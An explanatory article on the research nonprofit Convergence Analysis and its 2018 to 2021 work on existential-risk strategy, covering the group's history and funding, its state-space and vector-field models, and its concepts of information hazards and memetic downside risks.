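# Convergence Analysis, 2018 to 2021: research on strategy for reducing existential risk

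## The group, its people and its history

Convergence Analysis is a small nonprofit research group that studies how best to reduce existential risk. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. A pandemic that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A war that killed hundreds of millions of people would not be one if the survivors could eventually rebuild. People in the field often shorten the term to x-risk.

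The group's founders, Justin Shovelain and David Kristoffersson, wanted to know how to choose among the many ways to make a catastrophe less likely, which they called strategy research. They did not specialise in any single danger. *Convergence Analysis*, the group's profile on the donation site Every.org, gives nuclear technology, bioengineering and artificial intelligence (AI) as examples of technologies that bring both opportunity and peril. It describes the group's core activity as basic research to build firmer theory for reducing existential risk, using methods from fields including philosophy, mathematics, computer science and psychology. Donors were therefore paying mostly for concepts and models, which would do good only if somebody else used them to make a better decision.

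Between 2018 and 2021 the group published mainly on two public discussion sites, the EA Forum and LessWrong. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. LessWrong serves the rationalist community, whose members want to reason better and have long worried about advanced AI. On both sites, authors post essays without peer review, and readers vote and comment on them. This suited a group of two or three people, because it could publish quickly and at almost no cost, and many of the people who fund or carry out work on existential risk read the two sites. But without peer review to vouch for the posts, anyone who wants to judge the group has to read and assess them directly.

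### When the group began

Accounts of the founding differ. Larks, a pseudonymous donor who reviewed AI safety research and charities every year from 2016 to 2021, wrote in 2020 that Shovelain had founded an earlier version of the group in 2015 and that Kristoffersson had joined as cofounder in 2018. A year later Larks named both men as founders and gave only 2018 as the date, explaining that the group had incorporated and received its first grant that year. *Announcing Convergence Analysis* (Kristoffersson and Cheng, 2024) describes a research collaboration between Kristoffersson and Shovelain from 2017 to 2021.

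The accounts are mostly consistent. Shovelain seems to have started something on his own in 2015, Kristoffersson began working with him in 2017, and in 2018 they formalised the arrangement as a registered nonprofit, with Kristoffersson as cofounder. Cause IQ's *Program areas at Convergence Analysis*, an entry in a directory of American nonprofits, also gives 2018 as the year the organisation formed. The 2015 date has the least support, since it rests on one sentence by Larks, who dropped it from the next year's review, and Kristoffersson and Cheng did not mention an earlier version of the group.

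Incorporation did not change much at first. Siviq's *Convergence Analysis* summarises the nonprofit's 2019 tax return, which shows $500 of revenue, no expenses and $500 of assets at the end of the year. The nonprofit must have started 2019 with no money, so any grant from 2018 had either been spent already or never passed through it. Yet Larks recorded that the group spent $50,000 in 2019. The figures can both be right if the founders paid for their work some other way, such as with grants made to them personally, but this is a guess. The sources nearly agree for 2020. The nonprofit reported $15,186 in expenses, and Larks put the group's spending at $13,000 in one review and $14,000 in the next, so by then the money for the research probably did pass through the nonprofit.

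All this suggests that Convergence became a legal body in 2018. Its research more likely began in 2017, the year given by one of the two people who were doing it.

### The people

In 2020 Shovelain and Kristoffersson were the only full-time members. Larks wrote that Michael Aird had worked part-time in the first half of 2020 and that Alexandra Johnson had also worked part-time for a while, but gave no dates for her. Kristoffersson and Cheng mentioned a "diverse group of collaborators" in these years but did not name them.

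Kristoffersson also helped plan the first AI Safety Camp, according to Linda Linsefors, who co-founded the camp in 2018 to bring newcomers into technical research on AI safety. He now describes himself on the EA Forum as chief executive of Convergence. Judging by the posts he signed, Shovelain was more interested in the mathematics of preferences and goals. He wrote with Aird in 2020, and later with Joar Skalse and Jeremy Gillen, neither of whom Larks listed as staff.

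The team was tiny even for its field. It had two full-time researchers, so one part-time writer joining or leaving could change what the group produced in a year, and something like this seems to have happened in 2020.

### What it published, and when

The group's output is hard to count because its posts appeared under the names of individuals. Some posts stated the connection at the top, such as Kristoffersson's post on information hazards, the risks that arise when true information spreads, which was marked as written for Convergence Analysis. Other cases are less clear. Larks reviewed a 2020 post by Aird on failures in technology forecasting, but listed it among the work of unaffiliated authors. LessWrong's *Convergence Analysis (org)*, an index of posts that users have tagged with the group's name, helps with later years, although it gives only rough ages.

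The main publications fall into this order:

| Period | Publications |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The group's case for strategy research, on the EA Forum |
| 2020 | *Using vector fields to visualise preferences and make them consistent*; *Memetic downside risks*; *Existential risks are not just about humanity*; the post on information hazards |
| December 2020 to November 2021 | No public research that Larks considered relevant |
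| About 2022 | *Goodhart's Law Causal Diagrams*; *Updating Utility Functions* |
| 2023 | *Update on the UK AI Taskforce & upcoming AI Safety Summit* |
| 2024 | Twenty articles, among them *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* and *2024 State of the AI Regulatory Landscape* |
| Early 2025 | *The Manhattan Trap*; *Bounded AI might be viable* |

Output rose in 2019, peaked in 2020 and then stopped for about a year. Larks discussed three of the group's pieces from 2020 and linked to several more that the founders had recommended. Of the three, Aird wrote *Existential risks are not just about humanity* alone, *Memetic downside risks* with colleagues, and the post on vector fields with Shovelain. The vector fields post drew 32 comments on LessWrong, more than any other post near the top of the site's index for the group. Aird's part-time work ended in the middle of 2020, and Larks found nothing relevant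 to report from the twelve months beginning that December.

The timing suggests, but does not prove, that it was Aird who turned the group's thinking into finished posts. The founders co-wrote some of the pieces, Larks reviewed only work that bore on AI or on existential risk as a whole, and the founders had other work in 2021. Kristoffersson and Cheng also wrote that the two founders had worked steadily on foundational research throughout the period and had published "some findings" from it. If so, the group paused its publishing in 2021 but perhaps not its research, though donors at the time could read only what was public.

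The two posts about goals and utility functions most likely came out between December 2021 and the middle of 2022. LessWrong listed both as four years old in December 2025, which puts them between the middle of 2021 and the middle of 2022, and Larks saw nothing relevant up to the end of November 2021. Shovelain is an author of both.

### Advice to Lionheart Ventures

According to Larks, the founders advised the investment firm Lionheart Ventures in 2021 on investing ethically in companies connected with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. As part of this, they evaluated four such companies.

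The job suited the group's interests. Investing in an AGI company may speed up a technology that could prove catastrophic, but it may also give the investor some say in how the company handles the danger, or help a careful company outgrow a careless one. Weighing these effects is small-scale strategy research that informs a real decision, and the founders' theory was supposed to improve such decisions.

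The episode is weak evidence of the group's value. Larks did not name the four companies, describe how Convergence had judged them or report whether Lionheart had invested in any. Kristoffersson and Cheng mentioned Lionheart as an example of the "individuals and groups" they had advised, and named no others. Still, at least one outside firm wanted the founders' judgement, which matters somewhat because the group's other work consisted of free essays. It is unknown whether the advice was good or changed where any money went.

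The nonprofit continued its advisory work. According to Impala's *Convergence Analysis*, it reported in its 2023 tax return that it had advised organisations at the forefront of AI on making ethical and safe decisions. It repeated this wording for 2024.

### After 2021

By the end of 2021 the founders had new funding, which Larks called "substantial", and planned to hire several people the following year. Kristoffersson and Cheng say the larger team was built between 2021 and 2023. For 2023 the nonprofit reported two programmes besides its strategy research, one modelling competition between developers of advanced AI and the other studying technologies for defence against pandemics. Convergence was probably letting separate teams use its legal status, because the costs of these two programmes in the 2024 return, which Siviq reproduces, add up to exactly the sum entered as "sponsee fees".

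On 7 March 2024 the group relaunched as an institute for research on AI scenarios and governance, with a team of ten. Its subject had narrowed from existential risk in general to transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society. Kristoffersson and Cheng said this was because advanced AI now looked closer. They planned to map the ways AI might develop, analyse specific proposals for regulating it, and inform the public through books and podcasts. They kept something of the older programme in their plan to compare strategies across many possible futures and recommend those that worked best across all of them. Both founders stayed. The 2024 tax return lists Shovelain as president and chief executive and Kristoffersson as chief executive, each working forty hours a week, and shows no employees. The nonprofit instead paid "team fees" and reported spending on research in twelve countries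 outside the United States.

In its *Convergence 2024 Impact Review*, published in March 2025, Convergence Analysis reported nine staff and twenty articles for 2024, and said its funding would run out in June 2025 unless donors gave more. Its California charity registration was still current in mid-July. Neither record shows whether the group received the money or was still operating in 2026.

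## Strategy research and the models built for it

In 2019 the group explained what it meant by strategy research in an EA Forum post, *A case for strategy research*. Siebe Rozendal wrote it while working as a research assistant for Convergence, Shovelain supplied many of the ideas and Kristoffersson did much of the editing. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson defined strategy research as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal". On its own this tells a reader little. The definition gets its content from the other kinds of research that the authors set beside it:

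| Kind of research | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Values | What should we value? | Whether to make reducing existential risk the goal |
| Strategy | Given the goal, how can we best achieve it? | How to divide resources between risks that differ in size and timing |
| Tactics | Given the plan, how should we carry it out? | How to build trust between the US and Chinese governments over AI |
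| Informing | What is the world like? | How large each risk is, and how soon it may strike |
| Improvement | How can we do the other kinds better? | What role intuitions should have in moral philosophy |

The authors called values, strategy and tactics the "research spine" of effective altruism. Ethics supplies a goal, strategy research turns it into a plan with smaller goals, and tactics research works out how to reach one of those, before somebody carries out the plan. Informing and improvement research feed every level, but someone without a strategy would not know what to do differently on hearing, for example, of a better method for writing genes. The authors argued that people who skip the strategy level still act on a strategy, but one that nobody has examined, such as trying to persuade influential people of whatever seems important.

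Rozendal and colleagues accepted that there is no sharp line between strategy and tactics, and they preferred a broad definition of strategy research that includes finding facts to inform a strategy. They classed the charity evaluator GiveWell's choice of priority programmes as strategy research, and its evaluation of single charities as tactics or as work that informs tactics. This broad definition makes the case for strategy research easier to accept but harder to act on, since a donor who found it convincing could fund almost any careful work on existential risk.

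### The argument for doing more of it

The authors argued that strategy research is most valuable when a community roughly knows its goal, does not expect further reflection to change that goal much, and does not yet know how to reach it. They treated reducing existential risk as a settled goal and focused on showing that it was unclear how to achieve it.

The authors described clarity as knowing who the relevant actors were, what actions were open to them, how the future might develop from those actions, which sequences of actions made good plans, how to rank the plans, and that no important consideration had been missed. They judged that the field had only a basic understanding of each. They offered no survey or measurement to support this, but cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had written in *Superintelligence* that for many key parameters "we are radically uncertain even about their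 sign", meaning that nobody could say whether a change in them would help or hurt.

Such uncertainty is harmful because people who cannot tell helpful actions from harmful ones will take some harmful ones, and some of the damage will last. An activist might approach the wrong policymakers, or the right ones in the wrong way, and leave governments less willing to take existential risk seriously. The group later wrote at more length about these downside risks. The authors thought research was safer because it yields general recommendations, and other people have time to find mistakes in them before anyone acts. But they conceded that if researchers exaggerated the uncertainty, careful people might hold back and let careless ones take the lead.

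Research on an uncertain question is worthwhile only if the answer matters and researchers can find it at a reasonable cost. The authors had good evidence that answers could matter, because earlier thinkers had realised that AI and synthetic biology might be existential risks, and this changed what the field worked on. Questions still open in 2019, such as how likely civilisation is to recover from a collapse, could shift priorities in the same way. The authors had much less evidence that researchers could find the answers. They wrote that they believed some attempts would succeed and that it was hard to predict which. They also called the work neglected and described a new field with few established researchers, but did not count the researchers or the money.

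The authors also modeled how the value of research changes as a field matures. They expected the total value produced at each level of the spine to follow an S-shaped curve. Progress is slow at first because the goal may still be unclear and nobody has sorted the problems into separate questions. It speeds up as each answer suggests new questions, then slows when only minor or intractable ones remain. By then, research at the next level down is more valuable. Their rule of thumb was to "do research at the highest level that is most sensitive to new information", which they took to be strategy.

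The curve supports their conclusion less well than they suggested. The value of one more study is the slope of the curve, and an S-curve is nearly flat at the start. If strategy research was as immature as they said, the next study would have added little by itself, and its main benefit would have been to move the field closer to the steep part. That benefit depends on people funding the work until the field gets there.

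Rozendal and colleagues also discussed when acting should come before more research. If a catastrophe may come soon, a plan built from the top down would arrive too late, and it is better to act on the best current guess. If enough useful knowledge already exists but powerful people ignore it, money would do more good spent on lobbying or on helping wiser people gain influence. If someone else is about to do something hard to reverse, such as introducing a premature national AI policy, it may be necessary to step in early to limit the damage. In 2019 they still favored doing more research first, because they were unsure how soon advanced AI would come and thought that many promising strategies needed a long time to work. But by their reasoning, the case for foundational research weakens as AI advances, and the group's change of subject in 2024 is consistent with this.

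### Max Daniel's objections

Max Daniel, a researcher who later co-wrote a paper on defences against human extinction, made the most searching criticism in the comments under the post. He welcomed the clearer terms but thought the spine ran too much in one direction. Rozendal and colleagues had allowed that tactics research might sometimes raise new strategic questions, but Daniel considered this essential. He doubted that much useful strategy research was possible without tactics or data, and suspected that effective altruists had already done most of what they could without them on existential risk. He also asked for examples of valuable past strategy research and of the methods the group meant to use. The post had mentioned past discoveries, but not the research behind them or how it was done.

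Daniel was also less hopeful that more research would succeed. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, among others, had already put considerable resources into strategy research. If more of it were worth funding, he reasoned, he should have been able to name more useful results from the previous five years. He granted that there were some valuable insights, such as that human-made existential risks are much larger than natural ones. But he thought the remaining questions either were intractable or required close knowledge of a particular setting. He preferred that people gather facts, for instance by listing AI milestones for forecasters or interviewing American officials about how they understood AI.

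Kristoffersson agreed that the spine "glosses over a lot of the important dynamics" and that nobody could do useful strategy research with no data, but he thought a smaller amount would be enough and that deciding which data to gather was itself a strategic question. He named no past study as an example, though he argued that the whole idea of reducing existential risk had come out of research of this kind. He said he was considering follow-up posts on concrete projects and a research agenda. Rozendal withdrew a claim that had seemed to warn against any contact with policymakers. He said he had meant that trying to change things was risky, and agreed that observing and asking questions was mostly safe.

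Daniel accepted Kristoffersson's point about the past, but thought that such research had nearly exhausted the discoveries it could reliably make. He observed that they were now making different predictions, and that Convergence could prove him wrong by producing valuable strategy research within the next few years. Kristoffersson hoped it would, and added that foundational research might need time. This was a fair test, because one would expect great early discoveries both in a field with many more to come and in one that had already made the easy ones, and only new results could distinguish the two. The place to look for such results is the group's posts from 2020.

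### Breaking strategy into questions

*Four components of strategy research* (Aird, Shovelain and colleagues, 2020) describes strategy research as mapping possible actions and their consequences, combining actions into strategies, modelling the effects of each strategy, and ranking the strategies. A biosecurity example shows why it helps to combine actions before modelling them. A funder could pay for doctorates in the subject, recruit senior researchers or introduce experts to policymakers, and the value of each action depends on the others and on their order.

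One reader asked what was new about this. Aird answered that a good framework often seems intuitive because it makes explicit what people already half knew. Another reader guessed that modelling causes would be the hard part, and asked whether Convergence had done any such modelling. Aird said he believed the group would soon release tools for it, but did not point to a finished model.

The largest piece of mapping was Convergence Analysis' *Crucial questions for longtermists*, which Aird posted in July 2020. Longtermists are people who think that improving the long-term future should be a priority, and the collection was meant to help them see where their plans depended on different beliefs. It also served as a reading list and a kind of research agenda. Aird placed it at the strategy level, so he took longtermism for granted and left out most questions of ethics. He included a question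 if longtermists disagreed about it in ways that affected their choices, if some thought learning more would change their plans, or if some seemed not to have noticed it.

The questions fall into four groups: the big picture, emerging technologies, specific existential risks, and broader matters such as war and the collapse of civilisation. Aird arranged each group by topic and broke the main questions under each topic into smaller ones. The first question under nuclear weapons, for example, is how high the existential risk is. The answer depends on how likely various kinds of nuclear war are, how severe a nuclear winter each might cause, and what effects such a winter would have. The likelihood of war depends in turn on how likely an accidental launch is and how likely escalation would be after one. Aird did not go into details such as which cities would be hit.

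With this arrangement, two people who disagree about how much to spend on nuclear risk can trace their disagreement to the question they answer differently. Another question in the collection was how small a human population could become and still have enough genetic diversity to survive. A reader with a background in population biology replied that genetics was probably not the main worry. If a catastrophe left 10,000 people in a hundred scattered groups, they would be more likely to die out from harsh conditions, chance fluctuations or the loss of knowledge and technology than from a lack of genetic diversity. Aird had suspected this and became more confident after the reply.

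Aird mostly collected questions and left the answers to later work. He suggested surveying experts on what they believed. A commenter who had run similar surveys inside two research institutes was sceptical, because respondents had interpreted the questions differently and disagreed widely, and he suspected they had often made up their numbers on the spot. Convergence now had something close to the research agenda that Kristoffersson had mentioned to Daniel, but it still lacked the kind of result that would have won the argument.

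### A map of possible futures

In February 2020 Shovelain and Kristoffersson, in *State Space of X-Risk Trajectories*, tried to give people a common picture of where the world stands and where it may be going. In their AI example, the horizontal axis measures the world's distance from "unfriendly" AI, which would cause an existential catastrophe. The vertical axis measures its distance from "friendly" AI, which would help make civilisation permanently safe. The present world is a point in the upper right, where both distances are positive. If either distance drops below zero, the world enters a region it can never leave. Catastrophe lies to the left of the vertical axis, and lasting safety lies below the horizontal one.

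The model represents history as a path through this space. As technology advances, the world tends to approach both regions at once, and the outcome depends on which one it enters first. Nobody knows exactly where the world is or how it will move, so a full version of the model would replace the single path with a probability distribution that changes step by step, like a random walk with drift. The chance of catastrophe would then be the chance that the path enters the catastrophe region.

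Shovelain and Kristoffersson thought the picture could help researchers understand their disagreements. Two researchers who agree on how a safety programme would bend the path may still disagree on whether it would be enough, because they assume different distances between the world and unfriendly AI. If unfriendly AI is close, the world reaches it before the programme has bent the path very far. If it is further away, the same programme succeeds. Once the researchers see this, they can focus their discussion on the distance.

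Rozendal drew a practical rule from the model in a comment on *State Space of X-Risk Trajectories*. If friendly AI is 100 units away and unfriendly AI is 10 units away, a project has to advance friendly AI at least ten times as much as unfriendly AI, because that is the ratio of the two distances. A project that brings friendly AI 5 units closer and unfriendly AI 1 unit closer fails this test, even though it advances the good outcome more than the bad one. Ten such projects would bring the world to catastrophe with friendly AI still 50 units away.

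The rule is useful as a warning, but nobody can apply it with real numbers. Shovelain and Kristoffersson suggested measuring distance in hours of work, bits of information, computing time, calendar time or probability, but they did not settle on one, and each might give a different ratio. They acknowledged that the approach "won't do much good if it isn't calibrated or combined with more applied work". A reader in 2023 also doubted the geometry. He pictured the way to safe AI as a narrow ridge with deadly falls on either side, where every route to safety runs close to danger for a long time and favouring research that mostly advances safety makes no strategic difference. Two people can use the model to see that they disagree about how far away the dangers are, but they can't use it to find out who is right.

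### Preferences as vector fields

A strategy needs a goal, but people's preferences do not always define one. Aird and Shovelain addressed this problem in a January 2020 post that models preferences as a vector field, which assigns an arrow to every point in a space. Each point is a possible state of the world, such as a certain level of wealth and security. The arrow's direction shows which way a person would like to move from there, and its length shows how strongly.

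If the preferences are consistent, all the arrows point uphill on some landscape. The height at each point is the person's utility, a number for how much they like that state, and the field of arrows is called the landscape's gradient. Some preferences fit no landscape. Aird's example was Alice, who prefers car A to car B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. A dealer could keep swapping her car for one she prefers, charging her a little each time, without ever reaching one she would keep.

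A simple field has the same fault. Let x and y measure two features of the world, and let the arrow at (x, y) be (−y, x). The arrow at (1, 0) is (0, 1), which points up, and the arrow at (0, 1) is (−1, 0), which points left. Someone who follows the arrows circles the origin and returns to the start, having moved in their preferred direction at every step. Curl measures this tendency to rotate. For a field (P, Q), it is the rate at which Q changes with x minus the rate at which P changes with y, which here is 1 − (−1) = 2. No utility function can produce this field. If one did, a trip round a circle of radius 1 would raise the person's utility by 2π, yet they would be back in the state they started from, with the same utility as before.

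For comparison, every arrow in the field (−x, −y) points towards the origin, and the curl is 0. The field is the gradient of the utility function u = −(x² + y²)/2, whose graph is a round hill with its top at the origin.

Adding the two fields gives (−x − y, x − y). A person with these preferences spirals inwards, because they want to reach the origin and also to go round it. Aird and Shovelain proposed to repair such preferences with the Helmholtz decomposition, a result that splits a field into a gradient and a remainder with zero divergence. Divergence is the net flow out of a point: the rate at which P changes with x, plus the rate at which Q changes with y. The calculation goes as follows:

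1. Find the divergence of the whole field, which is −1 + (−1) = −2.
2. The remainder has no divergence, so the gradient must account for all of it. Look for a function u whose second derivatives in x and y add up to −2. The round hill, u = −(x² + y²)/2, is one.
3. Subtract its gradient, (−x, −y), from the whole field. This leaves (−y, x), the circular part, which is then discarded.

The corrected person just wants to reach the origin. However, step 2 involves a hidden choice. The function u = −(x² + y²)/2 + x would also work, and its peak is at (1, 0), so the divergence alone does not determine what the person wants most. One reader suggested choosing the utility function whose gradient differs least from the original field, measured by the squared difference over the whole region. This rule gives the round hill on a disc centred on the origin but a different function on a square, so the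 corrected preferences depend on the choice of boundary.

Aird and Shovelain had not yet carried out the procedure. They thought it should work in up to three dimensions and that a version for higher dimensions probably existed. Readers pointed them to the Hodge decomposition, which also works for choices between separate options, and warned that a field with zero curl may still have no utility function if the space has a hole. Mathematicians know how to deal with these technical problems.

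It is much harder to show that the corrected preferences are the right ones. Aird and Shovelain wanted to change a person's preferences as little as possible, but the person need not endorse the smallest change. In *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, the pseudonymous writer niplav later proposed adding or deleting as few preferences between options as possible. In Alice's case, deleting any one of her four preferences makes the rest consistent, but each deletion leaves her with a different favourite car. If her preferences are all equally strong, the Hodge decomposition treats all four as circular and leaves her indifferent between the cars. The mathematics gives no reason to think that Alice would accept any of these five corrections.

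Her cycle may also come from how someone questioned her. She may notice different features in each pair when she compares two cars at a time, but she would give a consistent order if she had to rank all four at once.

Some readers doubted that circular preferences needed correcting. Linda Linsefors, who had independently thought of a similar model, said it was perfectly valid to want to move in a circle or a spiral. A runner on a track wants to keep going at every point and is not confused. In her view, such preferences were inconsistent only if each point stood for an entire history of the world. Another reader brought up voting, where one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A, even when every voter is consistent. Removing the cycle then requires overruling one of those majorities.

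Aird replied that he was undecided whether it was better to make people's preferences consistent or to satisfy the inconsistent ones as well as possible. Anyone who uses the method has already chosen to make them consistent. That choice is a question for values research, which the group's case for strategy research had treated as largely settled.

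## Information hazards and memetic downside risks

In the first half of 2020, Convergence Analysis published *Information hazards and downside risks*, a sequence of five LessWrong posts about how well-meaning people can do harm. Reducing a risk usually requires talking about it, but talking about some risks makes them worse. The group hoped that clearer concepts and a few rules of thumb would help people notice this before publishing.

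### True information that can do harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) introduced the term "information hazard" and defined it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Bostrom left out false information because many of the ways it does harm are obvious, and he thought people overlooked the harm that true information can do. He catalogued those harms without estimating how common or serious they were.

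Three of his types matter most for existential risk. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea alone. Once one country has shown that a nuclear bomb is possible, others know that trying to build one may succeed. An attention hazard can arise even from facts that anyone can look up. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and public debate about the most worrying ones shortens the search. Other types, such as film spoilers, are trivial by comparison.

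Bostrom admitted that thinking about existential risk might do more harm than good, although he liked to believe that it helped on balance. The same uncertainty applied to Convergence's research.

Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* opens the sequence and mostly restates Bostrom. Aird, who wrote it, said it contained no new ideas of his own. He wanted to correct misunderstandings among people who used the term without having read Bostrom's 34 pages. Some of them applied the term only to information that harms the person who learns it. Aird also stressed that a hazard is a risk and may never lead to harm. A scientist's paper on a technology that might be dangerous creates an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe, because the scientist has to decide whether to publish before anyone knows if it is.

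One reader thought this was confused, and that information could be hazardous without anybody knowing it. Aird replied that the concept was most useful before publication, when people have to judge the risk by what they know. He added that it covered any risk of some harm, even from information that would do more good than harm overall. This makes the concept very broad, since almost any fact might hurt somebody. To limit this, Aird asked for a specific reason to expect harm, and he thought it unhelpful to call all biological research an information hazard.

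The same reader asked whether several pieces of information could be dangerous only in combination. Aird thought they could, and gave the example of some early nuclear physics, which would probably have been almost purely beneficial if certain later discoveries had never followed. But he preferred to call the early work hazardous by itself, because it made the later discoveries more likely.

### Where the two concepts overlap

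The group defined a downside risk as the possibility of a negative effect from something that is good overall, or that somebody expected or intended to be good. The second post sorts the possible effects of an action by whether they are positive or negative and whether anyone intended them. Downside risks are possible effects that are negative and unintended. Information hazards can be intended or unintended, because people may spread true information in order to hurt someone, or may hurt someone without meaning to. Four invented cases show how the concepts overlap:

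| | True information does the harm | Something else does the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody intends the harm | Both: a scientist describes a gap in a city's defences so that officials will close it, and an attacker reads the article | Downside risk only: a charity hands out a medicine that turns out to have bad side effects |
| Somebody intends the harm | Information hazard only: an engineer gives a militia bomb plans so that it can attack its neighbours | Neither: a swindler lies to a customer about a used car |

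Advice to be careful can help the scientist and the charity, who would rather avoid the harm, but it will not stop the engineer. The sequence addresses people like the scientist.

### Deciding whether to share

Aird (2020), in *Information hazards*, the third post, turned to practical advice. He argued that many people should consider the harm their information might do, but that constant worry would be paralysing and unnecessary. He therefore suggested a quick test to find the few cases that deserve careful thought. The advice amounts to four steps:

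1. Judge the information's potency, meaning how large an effect it could have.
2. Judge its "counterfactual rarity", meaning how unlikely people would be to have it if you kept quiet. If it is already well known, its rarity is low.
3. If potency or rarity is low, don't worry about it. If both are high, think carefully about who might use the information and how.
4. Choose whether to share it anyway, share it with careful wording or a limited audience, or keep it back.

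Suppose a walker finds 100 rare orchids in a meadow and wonders whether to post the location on a public website. The information is potent because collectors and conservationists would both care a great deal about it, and rare because nobody else seems to know about the meadow. If she posts it, there is a 60% chance that volunteers will come to tend the meadow, which would add 50 orchids, and a 20% chance that collectors will dig up 100. If she tells only the local wildlife trust, the chance of volunteers falls to 50% and the chance of collectors to 2%.

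| Choice | Expected gain | Expected loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post it publicly | 0.6 × 50 = 30 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | +10 |
| Tell only the trust | 0.5 × 50 = 25 | 0.02 × 100 = 2 | +23 |
| Tell nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Posting the location creates an information hazard but is still better than silence, and telling the trust is better than either. If the chance of collectors were 40%, posting would lose 10 orchids on average. If a popular guidebook had already printed the location, most of the people who might come would come anyway, so her post would add little to the gain or the loss, and she could stop at the second step.

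A real walker would not know these percentages. A researcher with a new idea about AI would be in a much worse position, because the harm might be extinction and nobody could say whether its probability was one in a thousand or one in a billion. Aird's test helps people decide when to think hard but can't give them the numbers they would need to reach an answer.

The table also assumes that only one person decides. Suppose ten walkers know about the meadow, posting the location would be a mistake, and each walker independently has a 10% chance of misjudging this. The chance that at least one posts it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and it is a good reason to ask others who have the same information before publishing it.

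Secrecy also has downsides. Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, because people infer that it is worth having. For example, *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A research group that withholds its work for safety also gives donors less evidence for judging it.

### How ideas change as they spread

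The fourth post, *Memetic downside risks*, is the most original in the sequence. Aird wrote it with help from Shovelain and Kristoffersson, and based it on an earlier post by Shovelain and Andrés Gómez Emilsson. In it Convergence Analysis defined memetic downside risks as risks of unintended harm from the way ideas evolve. "Memetic" comes from "meme", a word for an idea or other piece of culture that people copy from one another. The post describes three processes, which it borrows from biology:

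- Replication: people pass an idea on.
- Mutation: the copy differs from the original.
- Selection: people notice, remember and repeat some versions more than others.

Together these can replace an idea with a worse one without anyone planning it. The main example is 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. It popularised "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate more, but it always thought that only a minority of people should do this. Journalists and readers repeated simpler versions without that qualification. These were easier to remember and got more attention, and 80,000 Hours became known mainly for advocating earning to give. It concluded that this had put off people who would otherwise have been interested in its work.

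Bostrom had described a similar risk, which he called ideological hazard, where an idea does harm because of the other ideas around it. In his example, Bob believes that everything in a certain scripture is literally true and does whatever it commands. Bob then learns that it commands him to drink sea water. This information is accurate, but his other beliefs make it dangerous. Convergence focused on harm that occurs when the idea itself changes or one version crowds out another, and its analysis also covered false claims, moral claims and plans.

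Memetic downside risks and information hazards overlap only in part. Convergence suggested that claims for alternative medicine may spread because they are simpler and more impressive than those of mainstream medicine. Any resulting harm would be memetic, but not the result of an information hazard, because the claims are false. Conversely, giving weapon plans to someone who will use them is an information hazard even if that person never shares them.

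The authors expected ideas to evolve in four directions. The first is towards simplicity, since simple ideas are easier to understand, remember and repeat. They gave earning to give as an example, and connected this simplification with "hedge drift", Stefan Schubert's term for the way claims lose their caveats as people repeat them.

Ideas also evolve towards salience, becoming more striking. Convergence imagined an AI researcher who gives reasons to think carefully about existential risk. Several newspapers report this. The most popular article predicts extinction within 20 years, shows a picture of the Terminator and leaves out the researcher's suggestions for reducing the danger. Other papers copy that version, and people take work on AI safety less seriously as a result.

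It is mostly good when ideas evolve to become more useful, but more useful ideas also help people who are malicious or careless. Scientists have kept improving their methods, from microscopy to the scientific method itself, and better methods have replaced worse ones. This has brought great benefits and arguably also more dangerous technology. Ideas can also be socially useful. For example, people may adopt more extreme political opinions because these show loyalty to their group, and this may lead to bad policies.

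Finally, people often can't tell how useful an idea is, so ideas evolve towards perceived usefulness. For example, a scientist may report that a treatment seemed to work against cancer in a small exploratory study with an unrepresentative sample. A version in which the treatment definitely cures cancer sounds more useful, so more people repeat it, and the treatment receives money that would have done more good elsewhere.

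Some changes to ideas are random. In the game of telephone, for example, a message whispered from player to player usually ends up garbled. Chance also affects which ideas survive. The authors expected random changes to be harmful more often than not, because there are more ways to make an idea worse than to improve it, but they thought the harm would usually be small.

Their advice to people who spread ideas drew on three existing sources. They adapted Aird's test, so that an idea deserves careful thought if it could have a large effect and is not yet well known. They also recommended the Centre for Effective Altruism's "fidelity model", which favours academic publications and conversations in person over mass media and heated arguments on Twitter, and pointed to Schubert's suggestions for preventing hedge drift. They did not ask everyone to be more cautious, since some people might already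 be too cautious. But they warned that the first version of an idea is hard to correct, because a claim often continues to influence people who remember the correction.

An obvious drawback of the fidelity model is that careful methods reach fewer people. Suppose a newspaper article reaches 10,000 readers, 10% of whom understand the idea correctly, and a seminar reaches 50 people, 90% of whom do. The article produces 1,000 correct understandings and 9,000 mistaken ones, while the seminar produces 45 and 5. The article does more good overall than the seminar only if each misunderstanding does less than about a tenth as much harm as each correct understanding does good. This condition almost certainly holds for a recipe but may not hold for advice about whole careers.

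### What the concept predicts

The concept of memetic downside risks is useful only if it adds something to the common knowledge that ideas get distorted. The authors noted that critics call memetics common sense or speculation without evidence, and accepted that both criticisms had some relevance to their post.

"Memetic downside risks" predicted that people who repeat a claim would mostly lose its caveats, whereas random distortion would remove the main point about as often. It also predicted that fewer ideas would succeed by merely seeming useful where people can easily check the results. For example, a bread recipe that leaves out the yeast will not last long, because the bread fails to rise, but a career slogan that leaves out its conditions may last for years, because readers never see how another career would have gone.

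The four directions can conflict. A rumour often becomes more striking by gaining details, which makes it less simple. Methods in microscopy have generally become more useful and more complicated, while the idea of earning to give became simpler. Perhaps specialists keep complications when leaving them out would spoil the result, which would fit the point about checking. But the authors did not say how strong each pressure was or which would prevail. Without that information, almost anyone can explain an idea's success afterwards, because the idea is bound to be simpler, more striking, more useful or more impressive than some rival.

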